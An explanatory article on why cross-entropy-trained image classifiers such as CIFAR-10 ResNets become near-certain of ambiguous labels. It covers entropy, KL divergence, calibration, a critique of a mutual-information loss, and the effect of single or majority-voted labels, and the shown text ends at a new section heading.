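# Why image classifiers trained with cross-entropy become almost certain of ambiguous labels

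## Entropy, cross-entropy and a classifier's probabilities

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and developers usually train them by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the class stored for each training image. After training on a small dataset like CIFAR-10, a network usually gives nearly all of its probability to one class for every training image, even when people disagree about the label. Some researchers attribute this near-certainty to the loss itself, some to storing only one label per image, and some to training until the network fits every label exactly. Others see little harm in it.

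### CIFAR-10 and its labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew from a much larger set of tiny images. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 6,000 images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the classes as "completely mutually exclusive". Automobile includes sedans and SUVs, truck includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. In the binary version, each image occupies 3,073 bytes. One byte stores the recorded label, a number from 0 to 9 that gives the class, and the other 3,072 store the red, green and blue values of the pixels. The format has no space for a second label.

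Even when classes are mutually exclusive, an image may not show clearly which one applies. An animal cannot be both a cat and a dog, but a 32×32-pixel image may not have enough detail to tell which it is. Gala, in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, treats this uncertainty as a property of the data, not the model. More examples of the same kind do not reduce it, but a less noisy sensor or an extra source of information could.

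The "true" probability that a blurry image shows a cat has to be estimated. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) argue in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that people have to serve as the standard for image classification. As their estimate, they use the annotator distribution, which is the share of annotators who would choose each class for an image. It is only an estimate, since annotators can be careless as well as unsure, but the rest of the mathematics needs some distribution to stand for the truth, and this is the natural candidate.

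### Softmax, one-hot targets and the loss

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k and qₖ is the resulting probability. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which an image has logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Only the differences between logits matter, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 7.6 makes one class about 2,000 times as probable as another. Finite logits never produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

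During training, the network's output needs something to match. The usual choice is a one-hot target, which is a list with a 1 for the recorded label and a 0 for every other class. A soft label, by contrast, spreads the probability over several classes. With one-hot targets the cross-entropy loss over N images is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its recorded label and q(yᵢ | xᵢ) the probability that the model gives to that label. Every other class drops out of the formula, because its target is zero. If the textbook's image really is a chicken, its loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If it is a dog, the loss is −ln 0.10, about 2.30. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the recorded label approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so a confident mistake is very expensive.

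Training changes the network's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the target. For the chicken it is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so a training step raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The same formula holds for soft labels, so the slope is zero exactly when the prediction equals the soft target.

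### Entropy, conditional entropy and KL divergence

Claude Shannon's information theory supplies the vocabulary for uncertainty. An outcome of probability p has a surprisal of −ln p, so rare outcomes are more surprising than common ones. Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one class is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. For ten classes, the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

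For labels, what matters is the uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the image. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers*, who call cross-entropy a "conditional entropy learning" loss and hold it responsible for overconfidence, define this at two levels. The entropy for a single image x is

H(Y|x) = −Σₖ p(k|x) ln p(k|x)

and the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average of this over all images. Suppose annotators are unanimous on nine images in ten, and on the tenth they split in a way that has an entropy of 0.90 nats. The conditional entropy is then only 0.09 nats. A low figure for the whole dataset can therefore hide a good deal of doubt about particular images.

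Cross-entropy involves two distributions. It is the average surprisal when outcomes follow p but the surprisals come from another distribution, q:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

Writing ln qₖ as ln pₖ − ln(pₖ/qₖ) splits this into two sums:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ + Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The term D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. S. Kullback and R. A. Leibler introduced it as a measure of divergence between statistical populations, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ.

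### Why the true probabilities give the lowest average loss

The KL divergence is never negative. The proof needs only the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality at t = 1. Summing over the classes for which pₖ is above zero,

−D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ) ≤ Σₖ pₖ(qₖ/pₖ − 1) = Σₖ qₖ − 1 ≤ 0

and equality throughout requires qₖ = pₖ for every class. Mathematicians know this result as Gibbs' inequality. Now let p be the true label probabilities for an image and q the model's output. The entropy H(p) does not depend on the model at all, as the tutorial *Cross entropy and KL divergence* points out, so the only part of the loss that training can change is the divergence. That part reaches zero when the model outputs the true probabilities, and at no other prediction.

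Averaged over the true distribution of images and labels, the cross-entropy loss likewise equals H(Y|X) plus the average KL divergence, so it cannot fall below the conditional entropy. In the example above, with one ambiguous image in ten, no model could have an average loss below 0.09 nats on labels freshly drawn from the true distribution, and only a model with the right probabilities for almost every image would reach that value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite as a standard result that the expected loss is at its minimum if and only if the model recovers the true conditional distribution.

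Statisticians call a function with this property a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes Q can expect no better score from any other forecast, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is strictly proper, and its associated entropy and divergence are Shannon entropy and KL divergence. Higher scores are better in that paper, so the cross-entropy loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the recent literature uses the opposite convention, in which lower is better.

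Not every plausible score is strictly proper. Suppose an image's true probabilities are 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for bird, and a linear score equals the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Forecasting the true probabilities scores 0.46 on average (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), whereas forecasting cat with certainty scores 0.60, so training a classifier on this score would reward overconfidence. Accuracy, which Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, is proper but not strictly so: any forecast that ranks cat first scores 0.60 on average, whether it gives cat a probability of 0.6 or 0.999. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, which makes it harder to blame overconfidence on the loss alone.

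### One ambiguous image

Suppose that 60% of annotators call a particular CIFAR-10 image a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a bird. The entropy of this annotator distribution is

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats

The recorded label is cat. A typical classifier, at the end of training, might give 0.999 to cat and 0.0005 each to dog and bird, with a negligible remainder for the other seven classes. The entropy of that output, its predictive entropy, is about 0.009 nats, a hundredth of the annotators' figure. Its cross-entropy against the annotators is far larger, because the surprisal of an outcome with probability 0.0005 is 7.60 nats and four annotators in ten chose such an outcome:

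0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 7.60 + 0.1 × 7.60 = 3.04 nats

The entropy of the annotators' labels accounts for 0.90 of this cross-entropy, and KL divergence accounts for the other 2.14. The table compares the near-certain prediction with two others, with all values in nats.

| Prediction | Loss on the recorded label, cat | Predictive entropy | Cross-entropy against annotators | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
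| 0.999 cat, 0.0005 dog, 0.0005 bird | 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.04 | 2.14 |
| 0.6 cat, 0.3 dog, 0.1 bird | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 for each of the ten classes | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.40 |

The near-certain prediction has a higher cross-entropy against the annotators' labels than an even spread over all ten classes, which carries no information about the image. The near-certain prediction's cross-entropy can exceed 2.30, the maximum entropy for ten classes, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. When only the recorded label counts, the near-certain prediction has by far the lowest cross-entropy of the three.

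Three quantities in this example are easy to confuse. The training loss compares the model's output with the recorded label. Predictive entropy depends only on the model's output, so a model can have very low predictive entropy and still be wrong. For example, a probability of 0.999 on dog would also give an entropy of 0.009 nats, but the loss on the recorded label would be 7.60. The entropy of the annotator distribution depends only on people and the image, so training doesn't change it. When the training loss on an image is close to zero, its predictive entropy must be too, but neither measures how much annotators disagree.

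A fair comparison has to look at the probability of each class as well as the entropy, because two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ. A model that gave 0.6 to bird, 0.3 to cat and 0.1 to dog would match the annotators' entropy of 0.90 nats but have the classes in the wrong order, and its cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution would be 1.46 nats.

"Entropy minimisation" on unlabelled images differs from cross-entropy training. It lowers the entropy of the model's prediction, H(q), which is smallest when the model is certain of any one class, right or wrong. Cross-entropy, H(p, q), also depends on a target distribution p. If p is the annotators' 60/30/10 split for the ambiguous image, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's prediction is equally uncertain, with the same 60/30/10 probabilities.

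### Calibration and temperature scaling

Most work on overconfidence does not compare a model with annotators. It asks whether the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top class, matches how often that class is correct. Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the label and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

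With finite data nobody can check this for every value of p, so researchers sort predictions into M bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.95, and the other 400 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.044, or 4.4%.

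Calibration is measured over groups of predictions, so a perfectly calibrated model can still have the wrong confidence on every image. Suppose 60 of 100 images are unmistakable and 40 are even toss-ups between two classes. A model that gives its top class a probability of 0.8 on every image will be right about 60 + 20 = 80 times, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is too low on the clear images, where it should be 1, and too high on the ambiguous ones, where it should be 0.5.

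Temperature scaling is a simple repair for poor calibration. After training, one divides all logits by a single positive number T before applying softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even spread, and a T below 1 moves them towards certainty. Temperature scaling keeps the network's weights fixed and sets T to the value that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out images. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. In 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 4.6% to 0.83%.

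On the ambiguous image, a temperature of 4 would lower the top probability from 0.999 to about 0.77 and give dog and bird 0.115 each, ignoring the other seven classes. These probabilities are much closer to the annotators' choices. However, dog and bird have equal logits, so their probabilities stay equal at any temperature, even though three times as many annotators chose dog as bird. The same temperature also applies to every image, clear or ambiguous.

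### The missing uncertainty

If training minimised the average loss over the true distribution, and the network were flexible enough, this repair would be unnecessary. At the near-certain prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to the logits, measured against the annotator distribution, is roughly 0.40 for cat, −0.30 for dog and −0.10 for bird. Each step would therefore lower the cat logit and raise the other two until the output reached 60/30/10. Against the recorded label, the slope is −0.001 for cat and 0.0005 for each of the others, so the cat logit keeps rising, though very slowly.

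Peterson and colleagues found that the classifiers of 2019 did not show human-like uncertainty by default. A network that fits all 50,000 recorded labels has a training loss near zero. When some images are truly ambiguous, that is below the conditional entropy, which is the lowest possible average loss over the true label distribution. The puzzle is why training with cross-entropy produces models that show almost no uncertainty, when the loss is ideally minimized by predicting the true label probabilities.

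## The view that the loss is to blame

One view is that the loss itself makes networks ignore label uncertainty. Yi and colleagues, who named this loss the "conditional entropy learning loss", argue that the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is so small compared with the information in an image that networks treat it as zero. They add a loss term meant to make a network learn the mutual information between images and labels. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from 73.2% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10.

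The name fits the ideal loss over the true label distribution, but the explanation based on it is weak. The extra term has the same minimum on the training set as ordinary cross-entropy, and much of the gain in accuracy could come from a larger effective learning rate.

### The argument from size

Cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL divergence. If the label frequencies stored for each training image matched the true probabilities, the lowest training loss a network could reach would therefore be the conditional entropy, H(Y|X). Yet training losses are usually close to zero, so Yi and colleagues conclude that the trained network "completely ignores the conditional entropy".

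To explain this, they compare labels with images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. There are ten classes, so a label carries at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. An image has 784 pixels with 256 possible grey levels each, so it carries at most 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits. They argue that because this gap is so large, a network tends to ignore any uncertainty that remains about the label once it has the image.

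Yi and colleagues also blame one-hot targets, which record only one class per image. One MNIST digit is labeled 4 but looks like a 9. A photograph in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, shows a cauliflower and a pencil but is labeled only as cauliflower. Yi and colleagues reject both collecting several labels per image and training on soft labels as the main solution, because extra annotation is laborious and artificial soft labels can be biased. In their view, soft labels also keep the focus on a quantity that is too small to learn well.

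On CIFAR-10, Yi and colleagues found that the conditional entropy learned with cross-entropy was "very small", meaning that the model treated an image as leaving almost no doubt about its label. They argue that real images leave much more doubt, and print several ambiguous examples in an appendix. The examples make this plausible, but Yi and colleagues did not collect votes from annotators or measure the ambiguity in any other way. A few chosen images are not enough to tell whether the average H(Y|X) is 0.3 nats or 0.01.

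Their "learned conditional entropy" is the cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the recorded labels, which is the same as the loss. A value near zero can only come from the training images. On test images, their ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy was wrong 26.8% of the time. A wrong prediction gives the recorded label a probability of at most 0.5, which means a loss of at least 0.69 nats, so the average test loss must be at least 0.268 × 0.69 = 0.19 nats. The near-zero value is therefore evidence that the network fitted its training labels, but it tells us little about the network's uncertainty on new images.

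### The mutual information loss

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

With ten equally common classes, the label entropy H(Y) is 2.30 nats, so if the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is 0.09 nats, the mutual information is 2.21 nats. On MNIST, Yi and colleagues report a learned mutual information of about 2.1 nats and a learned conditional entropy of about 0.1 nats. They expect a network to have more trouble ignoring the larger of the two.

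Their loss adds a weighted term to the cross-entropy loss L:

L + λ H(P̂, Q)

Here P̂ is the distribution of recorded labels in a batch of training images, Q is the network's own estimate of that distribution, and λ is the weight. Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, so the sum is not an estimate of it. The reasoning for using the sum is that minimising each cross-entropy brings it as close as possible to the entropy that is its lower bound, so the network learns both entropies accurately.

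For CIFAR-10 they set λ to 50 and trained five networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) in batches of 256. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at 0.001. They used no data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) and no weight decay (a small shrinking of the weights at every step).

They compared the new loss with plain cross-entropy and three variants. Label smoothing moves a fixed 10% of the target probability from the recorded label to the other classes. A confidence penalty rewards predictions with high entropy. Label correction instead rewards low entropy, on the theory that the network's predictions become more reliable than noisy labels as training goes on. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

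| Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | Label correction | Mutual information loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 80.3 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 86.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.2 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 83.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 67.7 | 76.2 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 60.4 | 55.4 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 |

The gains range from 6.3 to 15.8 percentage points, far more than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Yi and colleagues set λ to 10 and ran each network once. The accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 36.5% to 49.2%. The gains on MNIST were small, for example from 98.1% to 98.4% for a convolutional network. They give λ for MNIST as both 100,000 and 50, so it is unclear which value they used.

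Accuracy depends only on which class a network gives the highest probability, so a network can become more accurate without recovering the missing uncertainty. Yi and colleagues report neither calibration error nor a comparison with annotators' votes, so their experiments do not show whether the new loss makes networks less certain of ambiguous images.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The argument that the network learns H(Y|X) because that is the minimum of the loss assumes that the training targets match the true label probabilities. One-hot targets do not match them on any ambiguous image. These targets have zero entropy, so the lowest possible training loss is also zero, however uncertain the true labels are. A network that reaches zero loss has correctly learned the conditional entropy of its targets.

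Yi and colleagues include a correction for mismatched data, which multiplies each observed label probability by the ratio of the true probability to the observed one. But for an image with a 60/30/10 split and a one-hot target of cat, the observed probability of dog is zero, so the ratio is undefined. In practice they set every ratio to 1, which assumes that the observed and true probabilities are equal. The theorem's statement also mistakenly multiplies the network's probabilities by the ratio, whereas the proof divides them by it, and the inequality is valid only with division. This makes no difference when the ratios are 1.

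The size comparison doesn't complete the argument, because the number of bits in the image doesn't appear in the loss. The gradient with respect to the logits depends only on the predicted probabilities and the target, so a correct soft label would push back an overconfident prediction just as strongly for an image with a million pixels as for one with 784. Also, 6,272 bits is an upper limit that only images of pure random noise would reach.

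The argument would be stronger if it started from the rarity of ambiguous images, but it still wouldn't fit the networks in question. When only one image in ten is ambiguous, label uncertainty contributes little to the average loss, so a network with limited capacity might do well to use it elsewhere. These networks, however, have enough capacity to fit the recorded labels almost perfectly, and the loss corrects an error on an ambiguous image with a correct soft label as strongly as the same error on any other image.

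### Mutual information has the same solution

On a balanced dataset like CIFAR-10, learning mutual information and minimising cross-entropy are the same task. H(Y) is fixed at ln 10, so lowering the estimate of H(Y|X) raises the estimate of mutual information by the same amount. Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy*, proved that the two problems have the same solutions when every class is equally common, and *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator* (2021) restates the theorem. H(Y) makes mutual information the larger number, but adding a constant to a loss does not change its slope, so it cannot make the label uncertainty easier to learn.

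Qin and colleagues also tested this on artificial data for which they could calculate the true mutual information. They drew 12,000 points from each of five overlapping bell-shaped clusters, labelled each point with its cluster, and trained a four-layer network with ordinary cross-entropy. When each point was a single number, the clusters overlapped so much that the network's accuracy was only 74%. The true mutual information was about 1.03 nats, and the network's estimate was 0.99. Since H(Y) is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the true conditional entropy was about 0.58 nats and the learned value 0.62. This task is far simpler than image classification, and a small network cannot easily memorise tens of thousands of overlapping points. Still, the network learned a large conditional entropy almost correctly from one label per point, using the loss that supposedly makes networks ignore it.

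Yi and colleagues give a further reason to care about mutual information, a lower limit on the error rate of any classifier. With h standing for H(Y|X), which equals H(Y) − I(X;Y), the limit is

error ≥ (2 + h − √((h − 2)² + 4)) / 4

The lower bound on error depends only on the dataset, so it gives no reason to prefer one training loss over another. It is also false as stated. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and each image points to one class that is correct 90% of the time, with the other 999 equally likely the rest of the time. A classifier that always picks the indicated class is wrong 10% of the time, but the uncertainty about the label, h, is 1.02 nats, for which the bound gives a minimum error of 19.7%. The proof wrongly assumes that learning that a prediction is wrong never increases uncertainty about the label. In this example, it increases the uncertainty from 1.02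 nats to ln 999, or 6.91 nats.

### How the extra term changes training

The effect of the new loss depends on how it estimates the label distribution Q. Yi and colleagues give two formulas (their equations 31 and 32) as if they were equal. The all-images formula is the average probability of class c over all N images in the batch:

Q(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ q(c | xᵢ)

The matching-label formula adds up the same probabilities only for images whose recorded label is c:

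Q(c) = (1/N) Σ q(c | xᵢ), over images with yᵢ = c

Suppose a batch has one cat and one dog, and the network gives 0.5 to each class on both images. The all-images formula gives 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The matching-label formula gives 0.25 for each, which does not add up to 1. Yi and colleagues probably intended the all-images formula, because it is the only one in a shorter version of their paper and in most of the theory in the long version. They do not say which formula their code used. The following derivations are inferences from the formulas and do not appear in their paper.

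With the matching-label formula, Q(c) equals P̂(c) times q̄(c), where q̄(c) is the average probability of class c on images labelled c. The extra term becomes

H(P̂, Q) = H(P̂) − Σ_c P̂(c) ln q̄(c)

H(P̂) does not depend on the network. The rest is nearly the ordinary cross-entropy loss, except that it takes the logarithm of the average probability in each class, whereas cross-entropy averages the logarithms. Its slope with respect to the logits of image i is

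(1/N) × wᵢ × (qᵢ − eᵢ), with wᵢ = q(yᵢ | xᵢ) / q̄(yᵢ)

where qᵢ is the list of predicted probabilities and eᵢ is the one-hot target. The slope of ordinary cross-entropy is (1/N)(qᵢ − eᵢ), so with λ = 50 the total is

(1/N) × (1 + 50wᵢ) × (qᵢ − eᵢ)

Within each class, wᵢ averages exactly 1. An image that the network fits about as well as others in its class therefore gets 51 times the usual slope. In this kind of training, with no weight decay, multiplying every slope by 51 has the same effect as raising the learning rate from 0.001 to about 0.05.

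The multiplier varies between images. If the average probability in a class is 0.8, the multiplier is 7.25 for an image whose recorded label has a probability of 0.1 and 57.25 for one at 0.9. Images that are hard to fit, which probably include many ambiguous ones, therefore have less influence early in training. But the extra term reaches its minimum only when every recorded label has a probability of 1, so the network still learns to be certain.

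The all-images formula gives a different slope. For the logit of class k on image i it is

(1/N) × q(k | xᵢ) × (Σ_c r_c q(c | xᵢ) − r_k), with r_c = P̂(c) / Q(c)

When the network's average predictions match the label frequencies, every ratio r_c is 1 and the slope is zero on every image. The image's own recorded label does not appear separately in the formula. If the term covered all of CIFAR-10 at once, a network that gave 0.1 to every class on every image would minimise it just as well as a network that was always right and certain. The term contains no information about which images are ambiguous.

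Small batches change this, because the label frequencies vary by chance. One batch of 256 might have 30 cats and the next only 21. To match the frequencies in every possible batch, a network has to predict the one-hot target on every image. This is because swapping one image in a batch for another keeps the averages matched only if both images have the same gap between prediction and target. So all images must have the same gap, and since the gaps in a batch add up to zero, each must be zero.

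It is also possible to estimate how strongly the term pushes in this direction. If the mismatches are small and the network's predictions are right on average over the whole dataset, the weighted term averages about

λ × 10 / (2N) × (mean squared gap between predictions and one-hot targets) + a constant

For λ = 50 and N = 256, the factor in front is 0.98, so the term works roughly like a second fitting loss, similar in weight to the first, plus extra noise from the make-up of each batch. A larger learning rate is a less direct explanation here, but the new loss rewards certainty about the recorded labels with either formula.

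### The weak baselines

A learning rate of 0.001 is unusually low. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 usually starts at 0.1 and lowers the rate in stages. *Wide-minima Density Hypothesis and the Explore-Exploit Learning Rate Schedule* (2020) reports an average accuracy of 95.10% over seven runs of 200 epochs with this schedule, weight decay, and random crops and flips. *LRTuner* (2021) reports 94.81% for a baseline with the same schedule, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still starts at 0.1. The cross-entropy baseline of Yi and colleagues is about 22 percentage points below these results, and their improved network is still about 12 points below them, so their experiments do not show that the new loss would help a well-trained classifier.

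Leaving out augmentation explains only part of the shortfall. In *How to decay your learning rate* (2021), Wide ResNets, a related but larger family of networks, reached 92.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The network's design may matter too. The ResNet-18 in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* has smaller filters in its first layer and one fewer pooling step, to suit 32×32-pixel images, and Yi and colleagues mention no such changes. The design could explain a low baseline, but not the difference between two losses on the same network.

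The learning rate could explain that difference. In *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2022), a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation (a step that rescales signals between layers) did much better on CIFAR-10 with a rate of 0.01 than with 0.001, even though training at the lower rate ran for ten times as many epochs. *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018) also reports that networks trained without augmentation or regularisation (measures such as weight decay that limit overfitting) perform better with a higher rate. Yi and colleagues used neither augmentation nor regularisation.

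A higher learning rate can lower test error even when two networks fit the training data equally well. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, compared ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 that ended with the same training loss and the same overall size of weights. Their test errors still differed, and only runs with a large initial rate reached the best result. They attribute this to the random noise of small-batch training, which a large rate and weight decay together sustain. Noise may not fully explain the benefit, because the experiments in *Self-Stabilization* (2022) used all 50,000 training images at every step, which removes the noise from random batches, and higher rates still gave faster training and better accuracy on new images.

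The simplest check would be to train the same ResNet-18 with plain cross-entropy at a learning rate of about 0.05. If its accuracy rose to around 83%, the label-entropy term would explain little of the reported gain. Yi and colleagues report no such run. They say they tested augmentation and weight decay with the new loss, but they give results only for different batch sizes and values of λ. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiments or a reply to the paper.

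## The view that single labels are to blame

Another explanation is that dataset makers discard the uncertainty before training starts by storing only one class per image. A network trained with cross-entropy then learns what they recorded. This explains certainty on training images well, and networks trained on annotators' votes do make predictions that better reflect human uncertainty on new images. But one label per image does not force a network to be certain. Its certainty also depends on whether the label is one random annotator's choice or the class with the most votes, and on whether the network can fit every image separately.

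### The conditional entropy of a training set

Counting is enough to find the conditional entropy of a training set. Let p̂(y | x) be the share of copies of image x that have the recorded label y. Then

Ĥ(Y|X) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p̂(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Suppose a dataset contained ten copies of the ambiguous image from earlier, six labelled cat, three dog and one bird. Their average contribution to the conditional entropy would be 0.90 nats. No network could have a lower average loss on them, because it has to give identical images identical probabilities. But if every image in the dataset is distinct, each has only one label. That label's share is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the conditional entropy of the training data is exactly zero.

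This is true whatever the labels are. If someone labelled 50,000 distinct images by rolling a ten-sided die, the conditional entropy of the training set would still be zero, even though the die has an entropy of 2.30 nats. A network that reaches zero loss has therefore learned the data as recorded. It is impossible to tell from one image and its recorded label whether the image is ambiguous. The only possible evidence is similar images with different labels.

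### Sampled labels and voted labels

Whether a dataset contains such evidence depends on how its makers chose the labels. Suppose 1,000 distinct photographs look much alike, and annotators would split 60/30/10 between cat, dog and bird on each one.

If the makers ask one random annotator about each photograph, they will record roughly 600 cats, 300 dogs and 100 birds. A network that gives every photograph the same probabilities then reaches its lowest loss, 0.90 nats, by predicting 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% bird. More photographs would make this estimate more precise. Single labels therefore preserve the uncertainty across the population, and a network trained on a finite sample fails to learn it only if it is flexible enough to treat every photograph separately. Such a network can reach zero loss by being certain of cat on 600 photographs, dog on 300 and bird on 100.

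If the makers instead collect 51 votes on each photograph and record the winner, cat wins about 99% of the time. The best shared prediction is then about 99% cat, and a million more photographs would not change that, because the voting has removed almost all the uncertainty from the target. With three votes per photograph and ties broken at random, cat wins only 68% of the time, so more of the uncertainty remains.

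The labels in Qin and colleagues' artificial data were sampled, because each point was labeled with the cluster that generated it. This helps explain how a small network could learn the conditional entropy almost correctly. Image datasets usually have something closer to voted labels. According to Peterson and colleagues, the recorded class in benchmarks like CIFAR-10 is either the consensus of several people or the choice of the dataset's creators.

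Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyze how majority voting affects a simple model. They assume two classes, m annotators who answer independently, and log-odds that are a weighted sum of normally distributed image features. As the number of images grows without limit, the weights of a model trained on every vote approach the true weights, while those of a model trained on majority-vote labels approach the true weights multiplied by a factor that grows in proportion to √m.

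This happens because the model learns how likely a majority is to choose a class, not how likely one person is. Suppose 60% of people would call a picture a cat and 40% a dog, which gives log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A majority of 51 people would choose cat about 93% of the time, so the log-odds of the voted label are about 2.5, six times as large. In this model, voting multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so a suitable temperature could reverse the effect. In a deep network trained on photographs, the logits may not all be scaled by the same factor.

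Voting also has an advantage when annotators differ in how careful they are but the model assumes they are all alike. Cheng and colleagues show that if such a model is trained on every vote, adding annotators eventually stops reducing the variance of its boundary between the classes. With voted labels, the variance keeps falling in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of annotators. This is a good reason to use voted labels when only accuracy matters, but they still inflate the model's confidence.

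### Freezing a sampled label

One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of drawing only one label per image. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 annotator votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. They used 8,000 of the images for training and the other 2,000 for evaluation. In one version, they drew a new one-hot label for each training image from its annotator distribution at the start of every epoch.

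Redrawing the label from the annotator distribution during training is, on average, the same as training on soft labels. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, and over many draws the one-hot targets average out to the annotator distribution. Suppose a network already predicts 60/30/10 on the ambiguous image. Six draws in ten are cat, and each raises the cat logit with a slope of 0.4. The other four lower it with a slope of 0.6, so the effects cancel. If the label is always cat, nothing offsets the increases and the logit keeps rising.

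Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then held each draw fixed for longer. The table gives the cross-entropy, in nats, against the annotators' votes on the evaluation images.

| Training target | Cross-entropy against annotators |
|---|---|
| Annotator distribution (soft label) | 0.510 |
| New draw every epoch | 0.503 |
| New draw every 5 epochs | 0.546 |
| New draw every 10 epochs | 0.605 |
| New draw every 50 epochs | 0.669 |
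| Voted label | 0.728 |

In all five runs, each of the longer intervals gave worse results than a new draw every epoch. Training lasted 200 epochs, so a network whose labels changed every 50 epochs was trained on four draws per image, compared with one in an ordinary dataset.

Every row used the same loss function, which is strong evidence against the view that cross-entropy inherently ignores label uncertainty. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the single label from the effect of fitting it, since a frozen label may do harm only because the network has so many epochs to fit it.

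### The case for training on annotator distributions

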